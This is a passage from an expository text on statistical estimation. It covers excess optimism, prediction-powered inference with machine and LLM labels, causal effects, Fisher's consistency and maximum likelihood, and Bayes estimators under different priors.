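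Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, call this bias excess optimism. They prove that it limits how far the tuned estimator's risk can be above the oracle's. For shrinking several normal means by a common factor, the difference is at most 4σ², where σ² is the variance of each observation. That is a useful guarantee with a hundred means, whose sample averages have a total risk of 100σ². In Example A it allows an extra 0.4, four times the whole risk of X̄. With five or more means, the tuned estimator has a lower risk than the unadjusted observations at every parameter value. (It is almost identical to the James–Stein estimator, which achieves this with three.)

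Excess optimism can be much larger when there are more ways to tune. Tibshirani and Rosset cite Leo Breiman's rough calculation that it is about 0.84pσ² when any subset of p unrelated predictors can be chosen and none of them has any effect. In *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021) found that a formula in Tibshirani and Rosset's own analysis of choosing predictors omitted a term, and proved a corrected bound that preserves the main conclusions. The results on shrinkage did not depend on that formula.

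### Why accurate predictions can give a biased estimate

A prediction rule that is accurate on held-out data can still give a biased estimate of a parameter when its predictions are used as data. Suppose that 20% of a million galaxies have spiral arms, and that a classifier recognises every galaxy without arms but misses a quarter of those with them. It is wrong about only 5% of the galaxies, but it finds spiral arms in 15% of them, so the average prediction is too low by 0.05. Classifying more galaxies does not remove this bias. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the predictions were true, runs from 0.1493 to 0.1507 and excludes the true proportion of 0.20.

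If galaxies with spiral arms are coded as 1 and those without as 0, the classifier's average squared loss is 0.05. A rule that predicts 0.2 for every galaxy has a higher loss, 0.16, even though its average prediction equals the true proportion with spiral arms. The loss penalises every error, whereas errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. A small loss limits the bias, because the square of the average error cannot exceed the average squared error, but a loss of 0.05 still allows a bias of up to about 0.22.

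Even the best possible rule can make predictions whose average differs from the population mean. For a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, the rule with the fewest expected errors predicts tails on every toss, so the share of heads among its predictions is zero. Predictions equal to the conditional mean do average to the population mean, but a fitted rule only approximates the conditional mean.

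### Correcting the predictions with labelled data

Angelopoulos and colleagues remove the bias by measuring it. They start with N examples that have only predictions and a smaller random sample of n examples that also have true outcomes, or labels. Their estimate of the mean is

(average prediction on the N examples) − (average of f(X) − Y on the n labelled examples).

Prediction-powered inference estimates the mean μ of an outcome Y by averaging the predictions f(X) over the unlabelled examples and subtracting the average of f(X) − Y over the labelled ones. The first average has expected value E f(X) and the second has expected value E f(X) − μ, so the difference is unbiased for μ however inaccurate f is. The method requires the labelled examples to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, and f to have been fitted on separate data.

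In the galaxy example, suppose astronomers label 200 random galaxies. The share with spiral arms among those 200 has a standard error of 0.028. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.015, because the prediction errors vary much less than the outcomes. Matching that with labels alone would take about 670 labelled galaxies. The uncorrected classifier's estimate is off by 0.05 however many galaxies it classifies.

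Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar reductions in the number of labels needed on real data. On images from the Galaxy Zoo project, they needed 189 labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, against 449 without predictions. A question about protein structure took 316 labels instead of 799, but the reduction was smaller for one about health insurance, from 6,653 to 5,569. In all of their applications, the confidence interval that treated predictions as true outcomes did not contain the true value.

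The correction can also make the intervals wider than those from the labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) notes, because subtracting predictions that are unrelated to the outcomes only adds noise. *PPI++* therefore weights the predictions by how useful they appear to be. But the best weight has to be estimated from the data, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the labels alone holds only for large samples. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, report that for normal data with n labels, the weighted version beats the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.1 for 102 labels.

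Song and colleagues tested the method on 46,418 housing records with known prices and treated 1,000 of them as labelled. They estimated how price depends on income, night-time lights and road length. Across 500 repetitions, the corrected estimates were essentially unbiased and had narrower intervals than estimates from the labelled records alone.

They then ran tests that violated the assumptions. When they trained the prediction model on 1,000 outside records plus the 1,000 labelled records used for the correction, 90% intervals for the income coefficient contained the true value only 51% of the time and were less than a third as wide as the intervals from the labels alone. Because the model had been trained on the labelled records, its errors on them were too small to reveal its bias. In another test, they made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times more likely to have a label. Every method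 gave biased estimates, including the one that ignored predictions.

Social scientists now face this problem when language models classify texts for them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against the conclusions from human labels, the conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models of the time and about half with small ones. The error rate was almost 70% for hypotheses with p-values close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so part of the disagreement comes from sorting borderline results into "significant" and "not significant". A model's labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in these errors, while the choice of task accounted for 21%.

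Using 100 human labels alone, Baumann and colleagues found false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Correcting for the model's errors reduced false effects to the intended rate, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Removing a bias of unknown size makes an estimate less precise, sometimes much less when there are few labels.

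*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) also found systematic errors, with models using some categories more often than human readers did and others less often. To check a correction, the researchers took 2,184 passages that people had labelled, hid some of the labels, and compared the corrected trends with those from the full set. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the precision of corrected estimates can depend on whether they use the model's probabilities for all possible labels or only its most probable label. This may be because the single label discards information, just as predicting "tails" on every toss of the coin that lands heads 40% of the time discards the 40%.

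### When the outcome itself is missing

Causal effects are harder still, because nobody can observe them directly. The effect of a drug on a patient is the difference between what would happen with the drug and what would happen without it. Each patient either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. The squared error of a predicted effect therefore cannot be calculated for any patient, even a held-out one.

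A rule that predicts the observed outcomes as well as possible can give the wrong effect. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and that the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 for everyone:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe illness | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Doctors give the drug to 75% of the severe cases and 25% of the mild ones, and the records do not show severity. Of the treated patients, 60% recover, compared with 70% of the untreated. The Bayes predictor based on the records predicts 0.6 for treated patients and 0.7 for untreated ones. No other rule using the same information has a lower prediction risk, and its predictions would hold for new patients from the same hospital. Yet the difference between the two predictions suggests that the drug does harm.

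If a fair coin decides who takes the drug, severity is balanced on average. The recovery rates become 0.7 with the drug and 0.6 without, and their difference is the true effect. Random assignment also provides a substitute for the missing outcome. With recovery coded as 1 and non-recovery as 0, each treated patient's score is twice the outcome, and each untreated patient's score is minus twice the outcome. Half of the patients are in each group, so the average score equals the average effect. The squared error against these scores can rank estimates of the effect, just as held-out readings can rank estimates of θ.

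The scores are very noisy, since each is 2, 0 or −2 and the effect is 0.1. The correct estimate of 0.1 has an expected squared error only 0.01 lower than an estimate of zero, and it takes about 4,100 patients for that difference to reach two standard errors.

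## Proposing an estimator and proving that it is consistent

In most models, no estimator has the least risk at every parameter value. One response is to propose a sensible estimator, prove that it is consistent, meaning that it gets close to θ with enough data, and switch to a better one if it turns up. Fisher set out this approach in 1922, 17 years before Wald's first paper on risk, and did not present it as a response to any impossibility result.

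### Fisher's programme

In Fisher's account, someone first devises a way of calculating a parameter "from common-sense considerations". They then find its probable error, the distance from the true value within which half of the estimates would fall. Other ways of calculating the same parameter then come to mind, and comparing their probable errors usually shows that one is the most accurate in large samples. Sometimes they can also prove that one statistic contains all the information in the sample about the parameter, and Fisher then considered the problem completely solved.

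Finding a statistic's probable error requires knowing how the statistic varies from sample to sample, and in 1922 statisticians knew this exactly for only a few statistics. They had long known the distribution of the mean of a normal sample. William Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out the distribution of the standard deviation in 1908, and Fisher found the distribution of the correlation coefficient in 1915.

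The approach also depended on assuming a family of distributions with a few parameters. Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, calls this a crucial limitation because it gave Fisher the structure in which his other concepts had meaning.

Fisher proposed three criteria for choosing a statistic:

- **Consistency.** If someone calculated the statistic from the whole population, it would equal the parameter.
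- **Efficiency.** Among statistics that are approximately normal in large samples, it has the smallest probable error.
- **Sufficiency.** It summarises all the relevant information in the sample.

Fisher's example was the standard deviation σ of a normal population. One formula averages the absolute deviations from the mean and multiplies the result by √(π/2), or about 1.25. Another averages the squared deviations and takes the square root. Both give exactly σ for the whole population, so both are consistent. In large samples, however, the first has a variance of about (π/2 − 1)σ²/n, or 0.571σ²/n, and the second has a variance of about 0.5σ²/n. The ratio is π − 2, or 1.14, so the first formula needs about 114 observations to match the precision of the second with 100.

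Fisher complained that consistency was often the only test people applied, and that many of those doing the calculations therefore chose the formula based on absolute deviations. He thought that collecting 14 per cent more observations would nearly always be more work than using the better formula. According to *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922* (Aldrich, 1997), the 14 per cent figure goes back to Gauss, and Fisher took up the comparison in 1920 because the astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended absolute deviations, against the advice of most textbooks.

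Eddington's choice, the formula with absolute deviations, is better than it looks if the errors are not quite normal. Suppose that 2 observations in every 1,000 come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the rest. The two formulas then estimate slightly different numbers, but Eddington's has the smaller error relative to the number it estimates.

Efficiency measures how much of the data a method effectively uses. Halving a probable error usually takes four times as many observations, so Fisher assigned an efficiency of 25 per cent to a statistic with twice the probable error of the best one. The formula with absolute deviations has an efficiency of 1/1.14, or 88 per cent.

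Sufficiency is easiest to see in Example B. Suppose 15 of the 25 tosses land heads. The 15 heads can fall in 3,268,760 orders, all equally likely whatever p is. Once we know the number of heads, their order tells us nothing more about p, so the number of heads is sufficient. Fisher had found the same pattern in his 1920 reply to Eddington. Among samples with the same root mean square deviation, the distribution of the other formula's result does not depend on σ.

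### Two definitions of consistency

Statisticians now usually define consistency differently. An estimator is consistent if, for every margin ε > 0 and every value of θ, the probability that the estimate is more than ε away from θ tends to zero as the sample grows. This is convergence in probability, and it applies to a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size. Neyman and Scott (1948) use this definition in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. According to Savage (1976), in *On Rereading R. A. Fisher*, Fisher treated the two definitions as interchangeable for some time and eventually rejected the modern one.

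To prove that the sample mean is consistent in the modern sense, we need an inequality named after Pafnuty Chebyshev. Let Z be a quantity that is never negative, and let c be a positive number. Whenever Z is at least c, Z/c is at least 1, so the probability that Z ≥ c cannot exceed the average of Z/c. Now let X̄ be the average of n independent readings with mean θ and variance σ², and take Z = (X̄ − θ)² and c = ε². Since the average of (X̄ − θ)² is σ²/n,

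P(|X̄ − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²).

The right-hand side tends to zero as n grows, which completes the proof. In Example A, with ten readings and a margin of 0.5, the bound is 0.4, although the actual probability is 0.11. With 1,000 readings, the bound is 0.004. The argument uses the finite variance but not the normal distribution.

The same step works for any estimator whose mean squared error tends to zero at every θ. Hoff's weighted average, which gives a weight of 1/(n + 1) to a number picked beforehand, is biased for every n but still consistent. The first reading alone is unbiased but not consistent, because its risk stays at 1 however many readings follow. The constant estimators, which made a best estimator impossible, are not consistent either, because consistency requires convergence at every θ, and always reporting 7 is right only if θ = 7.

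The converse is false, since a consistent estimator can have infinite risk at every sample size. With n readings, the estimator X̄ − 0.1/X̄ from Example A becomes X̄ − 1/(nX̄). Its mean squared error is infinite for every n, but the adjustment is large only when X̄ is within about 1/n of zero. The standard deviation of X̄ is proportional to 1/√n, so large adjustments become rare as n grows, even if θ is zero, and the estimator converges to θ.

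Fisher's definition refers only to the population, so it covers only statistics that are determined by the proportion of observations at each value. Savage points out that this excludes some excellent estimators. One is the usual estimate of a variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. It gives 2 for the readings 0 and 2, but 4/3 for the readings 0, 0, 2 and 2, which have the same proportions. Savage's more serious objection is that the definition does not apply to data that are not repeated draws from one distribution, such as a time series.

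### Sample analogues and the method of moments

Fisher's definition also suggests a way to construct estimators, which is to find a calculation that would give the parameter if applied to the whole population, and then apply it to the sample. For example, the sample median is a natural estimate of the population median. Similarly, if a parameter minimises a prediction risk, we can estimate it with the number that minimises the average loss on the sample.

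Karl Pearson's method of moments extends this idea to whole families of distributions. Moments are averages of powers, such as the average of X and the average of X². The method calculates as many sample moments as there are unknown parameters, then picks the member of the family whose moments match. In 1894, Pearson applied it to the ratio of forehead width to body length in 1,000 crabs from Naples (Chen, 2016, *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*). The ratios were skewed, and Pearson suspected that two species were mixed together. A mixture of two normal distributions has five parameters (two means, two standard deviations and the share of one species), so fitting it this way takes five moments.

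A simpler example shows that the method of moments can give an impossible estimate. If buses run exactly θ minutes apart, someone who arrives at random is equally likely to wait any time between 0 and θ minutes. The mean wait is θ/2, so the method estimates θ as twice the average wait. Waits of 1, 2 and 9 minutes average 4 minutes, which gives an estimate of 8, but θ must be at least 9 because one of the waits was 9 minutes.

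Fisher accepted that the method was useful in practice but objected that nobody had shown it to be the best except for the normal curve. He calculated its efficiency for one of Pearson's families of skewed curves, now called gamma distributions. For a curve with a skewness of about 0.8, the estimate of the shape parameter had an efficiency of 27 per cent, so the method needed almost four times as many observations as the best one. The efficiency rose above 80 per cent only when the skewness was below about 0.3, where the curve is nearly normal.

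He also gave a case in which matching moments fails completely. Take a point at distance 1 from a straight line, draw lines through the point in random directions, and record where they cross the straight line. The crossings are distributed symmetrically around m, the position directly opposite the point, with density

1/(π(1 + (x − m)²)).

The crossings follow what is now called the Cauchy distribution. Extreme crossings are common enough that this distribution has no mean or variance, so Chebyshev's inequality cannot be used to prove that the average of the crossings is a consistent estimator of m.

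The average of 100 crossings has the same distribution as a single crossing. This follows from the characteristic function, E[exp(itX)], which determines a distribution. For one crossing it is exp(imt − |t|). For the average of n independent crossings, we replace t by t/n and raise the result to the power n, which gives exp(imt − |t|) again. Whether there is one crossing or a million, the average is more than 1 away from m half of the time, and more than 10 away about 6 per cent of the time.

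The sample median, however, is consistent. Its standard error in large samples is π/(2√n), or 0.157 for 100 crossings. The smallest possible is √(2/n), or 0.141, so the median is 81 per cent efficient. The sample mean is better than the median in Example A but inconsistent here, so an estimator's consistency depends on the model as well as the formula.

Observers often found that a few extreme readings dominated their averages, and some advised discarding those readings. Fisher thought this too crude. Unless there was another reason to reject an extreme reading, he preferred to take it as a sign that the errors were not normal and to use a statistic other than the mean.

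### Maximum likelihood

The criterion of sufficiency does not show how to find a sufficient statistic. To check one directly, a statistician would have to compare it with infinitely many others. Fisher therefore wanted a method that would lead to sufficient statistics automatically, and proposed maximum likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value under which the observed data have the highest probability, or the highest density if the data are continuous.

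For x heads and y tails in Example B, the logarithm of this probability is x log p + y log(1 − p), plus a constant. Its derivative is x/p − y/(1 − p), which is zero when p = x/(x + y). The estimate is therefore the share of heads, or 0.6 for 15 heads in 25 tosses. In Example A, the same method gives the average of the readings. For the three buses, the probability density of the waits is 1/θ³ if θ is at least 9 and zero otherwise, so the estimate is 9 minutes.

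Maximum likelihood does much better than the method of moments in the bus example. If the buses are 10 minutes apart and we observe ten waits, the method of moments estimate, twice the average wait, has a mean squared error of 3.3, compared with 1.5 for the maximum likelihood estimate, the longest wait. With 100 waits the errors are 0.33 and 0.02. The longest wait does better even though it is always shorter than θ and therefore biased.

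Maximum likelihood selects the same distribution however we label it. If we describe the coin by its odds, the estimate becomes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which describes the same coin as p = 0.6. Relabelling can, however, make an unbiased estimator biased. The share of heads is unbiased for p, but the odds calculated from it are biased for the true odds, because they are infinite whenever every toss lands heads.

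Fisher believed that the method always gave a sufficient statistic, but admitted that he was not satisfied with his proof. *From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015) points out that the summary he had prepared for the Royal Society in November 1921 stated the result without this reservation. Savage later constructed a counterexample with two coins, one of which sometimes rolls out of sight.

### Why maximum likelihood is usually consistent

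Proving that maximum likelihood is consistent took longer than proposing it. Doob (1934), in *Probability and Statistics*, gave what he described as the first complete proof of the method's validity, and Wald published a more general one in 1949. The main idea is that, as the sample grows, the average log-likelihood converges to a function that is maximised at the true parameter.

Let f(x; t) be the probability or density of an observation x under the parameter value t. The maximum likelihood estimate is the t that maximises

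Mₙ(t) = (1/n) Σ log f(Xᵢ; t).

1. For any fixed t, this is an average of independent terms with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, it converges to its expected value M(t) = E_θ[log f(X; t)], where θ is the true value.
2. M(t) is never higher than M(θ), because M(θ) − M(t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. To prove this, write M(t) − M(θ) as the expected logarithm of the ratio f(X; t)/f(X; θ). The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value is at most the logarithm of the expected ratio. The expected ratio is at most 1, because averaging f(x; t)/f(x; θ) with weights f(x; θ) just adds up f(x; t). The logarithm of a number no greater than 1 is at most zero.
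3. If different parameter values always give different distributions, the divergence is zero only at t = θ, so M has a single highest point there.

If the parameter can take only finitely many values, the proof is almost finished. Each wrong value has a lower M than θ, so with enough data each also has a lower Mₙ. Chen calls this case trivial, but notes that most of the general proofs elaborate on it.

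With infinitely many values there are two further requirements. The first is a gap: for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that M(t) is at least δ below M(θ) whenever t is more than ε away from θ. The second is uniform convergence, meaning that the largest difference between Mₙ(t) and M(t) over all t must tend to zero. Once that difference is below δ/2, every t more than ε away from θ satisfies

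Mₙ(t) < M(t) + δ/2 ≤ M(θ) − δ/2 < Mₙ(θ).

No such t can maximise Mₙ, so the estimate is within ε of θ.

Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, checked this step in Lean, a program that verifies every line of a proof. The usual textbook phrases, "by the law of large numbers" and "since the model is identifiable", were not enough for the formal proof, so Coretto had to replace them with uniform convergence and the gap.

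An estimator can be consistent only if the parameter is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give different distributions. If the readings in Example A had mean θ² instead of θ, no amount of data could distinguish θ = 2 from θ = −2.

An identifiable model can still lack the gap. Suppose that a beacon at distance θ ≥ 1 produces a signal of strength 1/θ, and that θ = 0 means there is no beacon. Each reading is the signal plus a normal error with variance 1. Each value of θ gives a different distribution, but a very distant beacon gives almost the same distribution as no beacon. If there is no beacon, the average reading X̄ is still positive half of the time, and the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is then 1/X̄ (or 1 if X̄ is above 1). As the number of readings increases, X̄ approaches zero and these estimates grow without limit.

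Wald's conditions rule this out by requiring the density of any observation to tend to zero as the parameter goes to infinity. They also require the density to change continuously with the parameter. As Chen explains, finitely many regions can then cover the values of t far from θ. In each region, the average log-likelihood is still lower than at θ, even if we pick the most favourable t separately for every observation. This reduces the problem to the finite case.

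These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Example A, the difference between Mₙ(t) and M(t) contains the term t(X̄ − θ), which is unbounded over the real line, so uniform convergence fails. X̄ is still consistent, by Chebyshev's inequality. Coretto discusses a similar case, a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The log-likelihood of a single observation has no upper bound, because the mean can equal the observation while the standard deviation shrinks towards zero. The estimates are still consistent because they depend only on the averages of X and X², which converge.

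### Where maximum likelihood fails

The problem of the shrinking standard deviation is much worse in Pearson's model of the crabs. If the mean of one normal distribution equals the first crab's measurement and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density at that crab grows without limit, while the second normal distribution keeps the density of the other 999 crabs above zero. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and fits that describe one crab and ignore the two species can make it arbitrarily large. This cannot happen with a single normal distribution, because the densities of all the other observations would fall towards zero. Chen notes that researchers often wrongly assume the maximum likelihood estimator is consistent for normal mixtures, and recommends subtracting a penalty for very small standard deviations from the log-likelihood.

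Neyman and Scott found a failure in a much more ordinary model. An instrument measures many objects, each twice. Object i has true value αᵢ, and all the errors are normal with variance σ². The aim is to estimate σ², which determines the instrument's precision.

Maximum likelihood estimates each αᵢ by the average of its two readings. If the readings differ by d, each is d/2 away from their average, so the average squared deviation is d²/4. The estimate of σ² is the average of d²/4 over all objects. Since d is the difference between two errors, its variance is 2σ², and the average of d²/4 converges to σ²/2. If σ² is 1, the estimate has mean 0.5, with a standard error of 0.022 for 1,000 objects and 0.0007 for a million.

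With k readings of each object, the estimate converges to (k − 1)/k of the true variance, so with ten readings it is still 10 per cent too low. The proof of consistency fails because the number of parameters grows with the data. Each new object adds another αᵢ, with only k readings to estimate it.

Doubling the estimate corrects it. Neyman and Scott anticipated this reply and agreed that the correction works, but called it "beside the point" because the corrected estimate is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate. Applying maximum likelihood to the differences d alone also solves the problem, because the αᵢ cancel out and the estimate becomes the average of d²/2, which converges to σ².

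Other models do not always offer such a simple solution. Zhang (2026), in *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters*, says the problem is serious in practice because surveys of households and firms often follow thousands of units for only a few periods. Statisticians can correct the bias, but the general guarantees usually require the number of periods to grow. They can also use equations that are insensitive to small errors in the unit parameters, but this generally leaves some bias. Removing the unit parameters completely, as the differences do, is exact but works only in models with a special structure. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) instead proposes modifying the likelihood in the paired case, using a test of how well each value of σ² fits the data.

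Neyman and Scott also showed that maximum likelihood can be consistent but inefficient. Suppose several photographic plates record the velocity of one star, and each plate has its own unknown error variance. If the variances were known, the best estimate would weight each plate's mean by its number of readings divided by its error variance. Maximum likelihood in effect uses the same formula with estimated variances. This gives too much influence to plates with few readings, whose variances are poorly estimated. Subtracting 2 from the number of readings in the formula gives a more accurate estimate. If half of the plates have 3 readings and half have 20, all equally precise, the maximum likelihood estimate has a variance about 12 per cent higher than the corrected one in large samples.

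### What consistency leaves open

Consistency rules out the constant estimators, the first reading on its own, the average of Cauchy observations and the maximum likelihood variance in the paired data. It still allows some absurd estimators. Suppose someone in Example A reports 7 until there are a million readings and the sample mean from then on. This estimator is consistent, because convergence depends only on what happens as n goes to infinity. Savage gave a version that equals zero until n reaches 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and noted that Fisher came to think large-sample properties give too little control for practical conclusions.

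All the estimators in this table are consistent. The figures are their risks when θ is 3. The weighted average puts a weight of 1/(n + 1) on zero.

| Estimator | 10 readings | 1,000 readings | 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.100 | 0.00100 | 0.0000010 |
| Sample median | 0.138 | 0.00157 | 0.0000016 |
| Weighted average | 0.157 | 0.00101 | 0.0000010 |
| 7 until a million readings, then the mean | 16 | 16 | 0.0000010 |

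Fisher's definition excludes the last estimator, because it depends on the number of readings as well as on their proportions. Savage suspected that Fisher would have counted this as an advantage. But his definition has a loophole too. One rule gives the mean of any distribution spread continuously over the real line, and 7 for any other distribution. It gives exactly θ for a normal population, so it satisfies Fisher's criterion. Yet it gives 7 for every sample, because a sample always consists of a finite number of values.

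A proof of consistency also doesn't show how many observations are enough. Savage considered the simplest proof for maximum likelihood, which assumes the data fall into finitely many categories and requires the share of observations in every category to be close to its probability. He estimated that this might take 10³⁰ observations if the categories are fine. Someone with ten readings has to compare the risks of estimators at n = 10, where their risk curves cross as before.

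## Averaging the expected loss over a prior distribution

Risk curves cross at every sample size, so anyone who wants to rank all estimators has to decide how much each value of θ matters. A prior does this. If π(θ) is the prior density, the average risk of an estimator is

r(π, δ) = ∫ R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ.

Each estimator now has a single average risk instead of a risk curve, so we can compare any two. The estimator with the lowest average risk is called the Bayes estimator for π. Finding it does not require knowing θ.

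### How to find the Bayes estimator

Minimising r over all functions of the data sounds difficult, but the problem splits into a separate one for each data set. To keep the notation simple, suppose that θ and the data can each take only a list of separate values. Let p(x | θ) be the probability of the data set x when the parameter is θ. Then

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_x p(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)).

Let m(x) = Σ_θ π(θ) p(x | θ) be the overall probability of x. By Bayes' rule, π(θ) p(x | θ) = m(x) π(θ | x), where π(θ | x) is the posterior probability of θ, meaning its probability after seeing x. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

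r(π, δ) = Σ_x m(x) [Σ_θ π(θ | x) L(θ, δ(x))].

The expression in brackets is the posterior expected loss of reporting δ(x). It depends on the estimator only through δ(x), which we can choose separately for each x. Choosing the δ(x) with the smallest posterior expected loss at each x therefore minimises the whole sum.

Unlike risk, posterior expected loss fixes the data set that did occur and averages over θ.

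Under squared error, the posterior mean minimises the posterior expected loss. Any random quantity Y with mean μ and variance σ² satisfies E(Y − a)² = σ² + (a − μ)². Applied to θ under its posterior distribution, this identity gives the posterior expected loss of a as the posterior variance plus the squared distance from a to the posterior mean. The loss is smallest when that distance is zero. Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, reached the same result by completing the square for each x. Under absolute error, the posterior median minimises the posterior expected loss.

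### The coin with a beta prior

In Example B, the calculation is easiest with a beta prior, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) for positive a and b. Under Beta(1, 1), all values of p are equally likely. When a and b are large, the density concentrates around its mean, a/(a + b).

The probability of x heads in 25 tosses is proportional to p^x(1 − p)^(25−x). Multiplying this by the prior gives a posterior density proportional to p^(x+a−1)(1 − p)^(25−x+b−1), which is Beta(x + a, 25 − x + b). Its mean is the Bayes estimate:

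(x + a)/(25 + a + b).

This is the share of heads we would get by adding a heads and b tails to the data.

We can compare the flat prior with a Beta(8, 8) prior from a food-safety study described in *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (Robert and Rousseau, 2018). The study required a prior for the probability that a contaminated chicken causes cross-contamination in a household. Two published models put this probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so the researchers chose Beta(8, 8), which has a mean of 0.5 and 95% of its probability between 0.27 and 0.73. If we use the same prior for a coin's probability of heads and see 15 heads in 25 tosses, the estimate is 23/41, or 0.561. The flat prior gives 16/27, or 0.593, and the share of heads is 0.6.

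Since x has mean 25p and variance 25p(1 − p), the risk of the Bayes estimator is

[25p(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)²]/(25 + a + b)².

The risk is [25p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²]/729 for the flat prior and [25p(1 − p) + 64(1 − 2p)²]/1681 for Beta(8, 8). Each of the three risks is the same at p and 1 − p, so the table covers only one side of p = 1/2.

| p | Share of heads | Bayes, flat prior | Bayes, Beta(8, 8) prior |
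|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0037 |
| 0.6 | 0.0096 | 0.0083 | 0.0051 |
| 0.7 | 0.0084 | 0.0074 | 0.0092 |
| 0.8 | 0.0064 | 0.0060 | 0.0161 |
| 0.9 | 0.0036 | 0.0040 | 0.0257 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0381 |

The flat prior's estimator has lower risk than the share of heads when p is between 0.143 and 0.857. The Beta(8, 8) estimator has much lower risk than the share of heads when p is between 0.312 and 0.688, but much higher risk when p is near 0 or 1.

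The average risks show that each Bayes estimator is best only under its own prior:

| Prior used for averaging | Share of heads | Bayes, flat prior | Bayes, Beta(8, 8) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.0067 | 0.0062 | 0.0152 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.0094 | 0.0081 | 0.0057 |

If all values of p are equally likely, the Beta(8, 8) estimator's average risk is more than twice that of the share of heads. Which estimator has the least average risk therefore depends on the prior.

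### A prior for a fixed parameter

Averaging over a prior does not require p to vary. Each risk in the first table assumes one fixed value of p, and the prior only sets the weight of each row in the average. If someone draws the coin at random from a large bag, the weights can be the proportions of coins with each value of p, and the average risk is the average loss over many draws. If there is only one coin, the weights can represent how plausible a person finds each value of p, and the average risk is the loss that person expects.

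Robert and Rousseau take the second view, that a prior models uncertainty about the parameter and need not be connected to how the parameter came about. On this view, someone who has not computed the 1000th decimal of π can give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, which Neyman's theory did not allow.

### Objections to priors and replies

Wald agreed that the Bayes estimator is the best solution when a prior exists and the experimenter knows it. But he thought that in many problems there are no grounds for assuming a prior exists, and that even when one does, the experimenter usually does not know it. Robbins had the same worry, and thought it partly explained why statisticians had proposed criteria such as unbiasedness, which do not need a prior.

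When nothing is known about a parameter, a common choice is a prior that treats all its values as equally likely. Fisher criticised this in 1922, and admitted in the same paper that he had based his own first argument for maximum likelihood on inverse probability. He objected that "equally likely" depends on the scale. Instead of p, we could use an angle α between −90° and 90°, with sin α = 2p − 1. Every p corresponds to exactly one α, so someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about α. But a flat prior on α gives p a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is Beta(½, ½) and not flat.

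The flat prior on p gives a 2% probability that p is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, while the flat prior on α gives about 13%. After 15 heads in 25 tosses, the estimates from the two priors are almost the same (0.593 and 0.596). After no heads in 25 tosses, they are 0.037 and 0.019.

Fisher's other example was a choice between two hypotheses, each given a probability of one half. If someone splits one of them into two versions that predict the same data, and gives all three hypotheses equal probability, the one that was split becomes twice as probable as the other, so an irrelevant distinction has changed the conclusion.

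One reply is to use a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. Harold Jeffreys proposed a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. Changing the scale multiplies a density by some factor and the information by the square of that factor, so the square root of the information changes as a density does. For 25 tosses the information is 25/(p(1 − p)), and Jeffreys's rule gives Beta(½, ½), the same prior that Fisher obtained by putting a flat prior on α.

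Jeffreys's rule removes the dependence on scale, but it has problems of its own:

- **It depends on the experiment.** If someone tosses the coin until the 15th head instead of 25 times, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), although the coin is the same.
- **It may not give a probability distribution.** In Example A it gives a flat density over the whole real line, which has infinite total probability. Statisticians call such a prior improper. The posterior is still a normal distribution with mean X̄, so the estimate is X̄, but the average risk is infinite for every estimator that does not know θ. Only the posterior expected loss is left to minimise.
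- **It can fail with many parameters.** Robert and Rousseau give the example of Neyman and Scott's paired readings. With Jeffreys's prior, the Bayes estimate of the error variance σ² converges to σ²/2, as the maximum likelihood estimate does.

Robbins thought such rules did not solve the problem, because they prescribe a form for the prior without showing that it is the right one.

Another reply is that a prior should state what someone believes, as in the food-safety study, and so need not be neutral. Fisher's objection to priors meant to represent ignorance then no longer applies, because an opinion about p implies one about α, and the usual change-of-variables formula converts one into the other. Stated beliefs can still be wrong or vague, and Robert and Rousseau recommend checking how much the conclusions change under other priors.

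A third reply is that the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. The estimate (x + a)/(n + a + b) is a weighted average of the share of heads and the prior mean, with a weight of (a + b)/(n + a + b) on the prior mean. For Beta(8, 8), this weight is 0.6% after 2,500 tosses but 39% after 25, so the reply does not help someone who has only 25 tosses.

### Wald's complete class theorem

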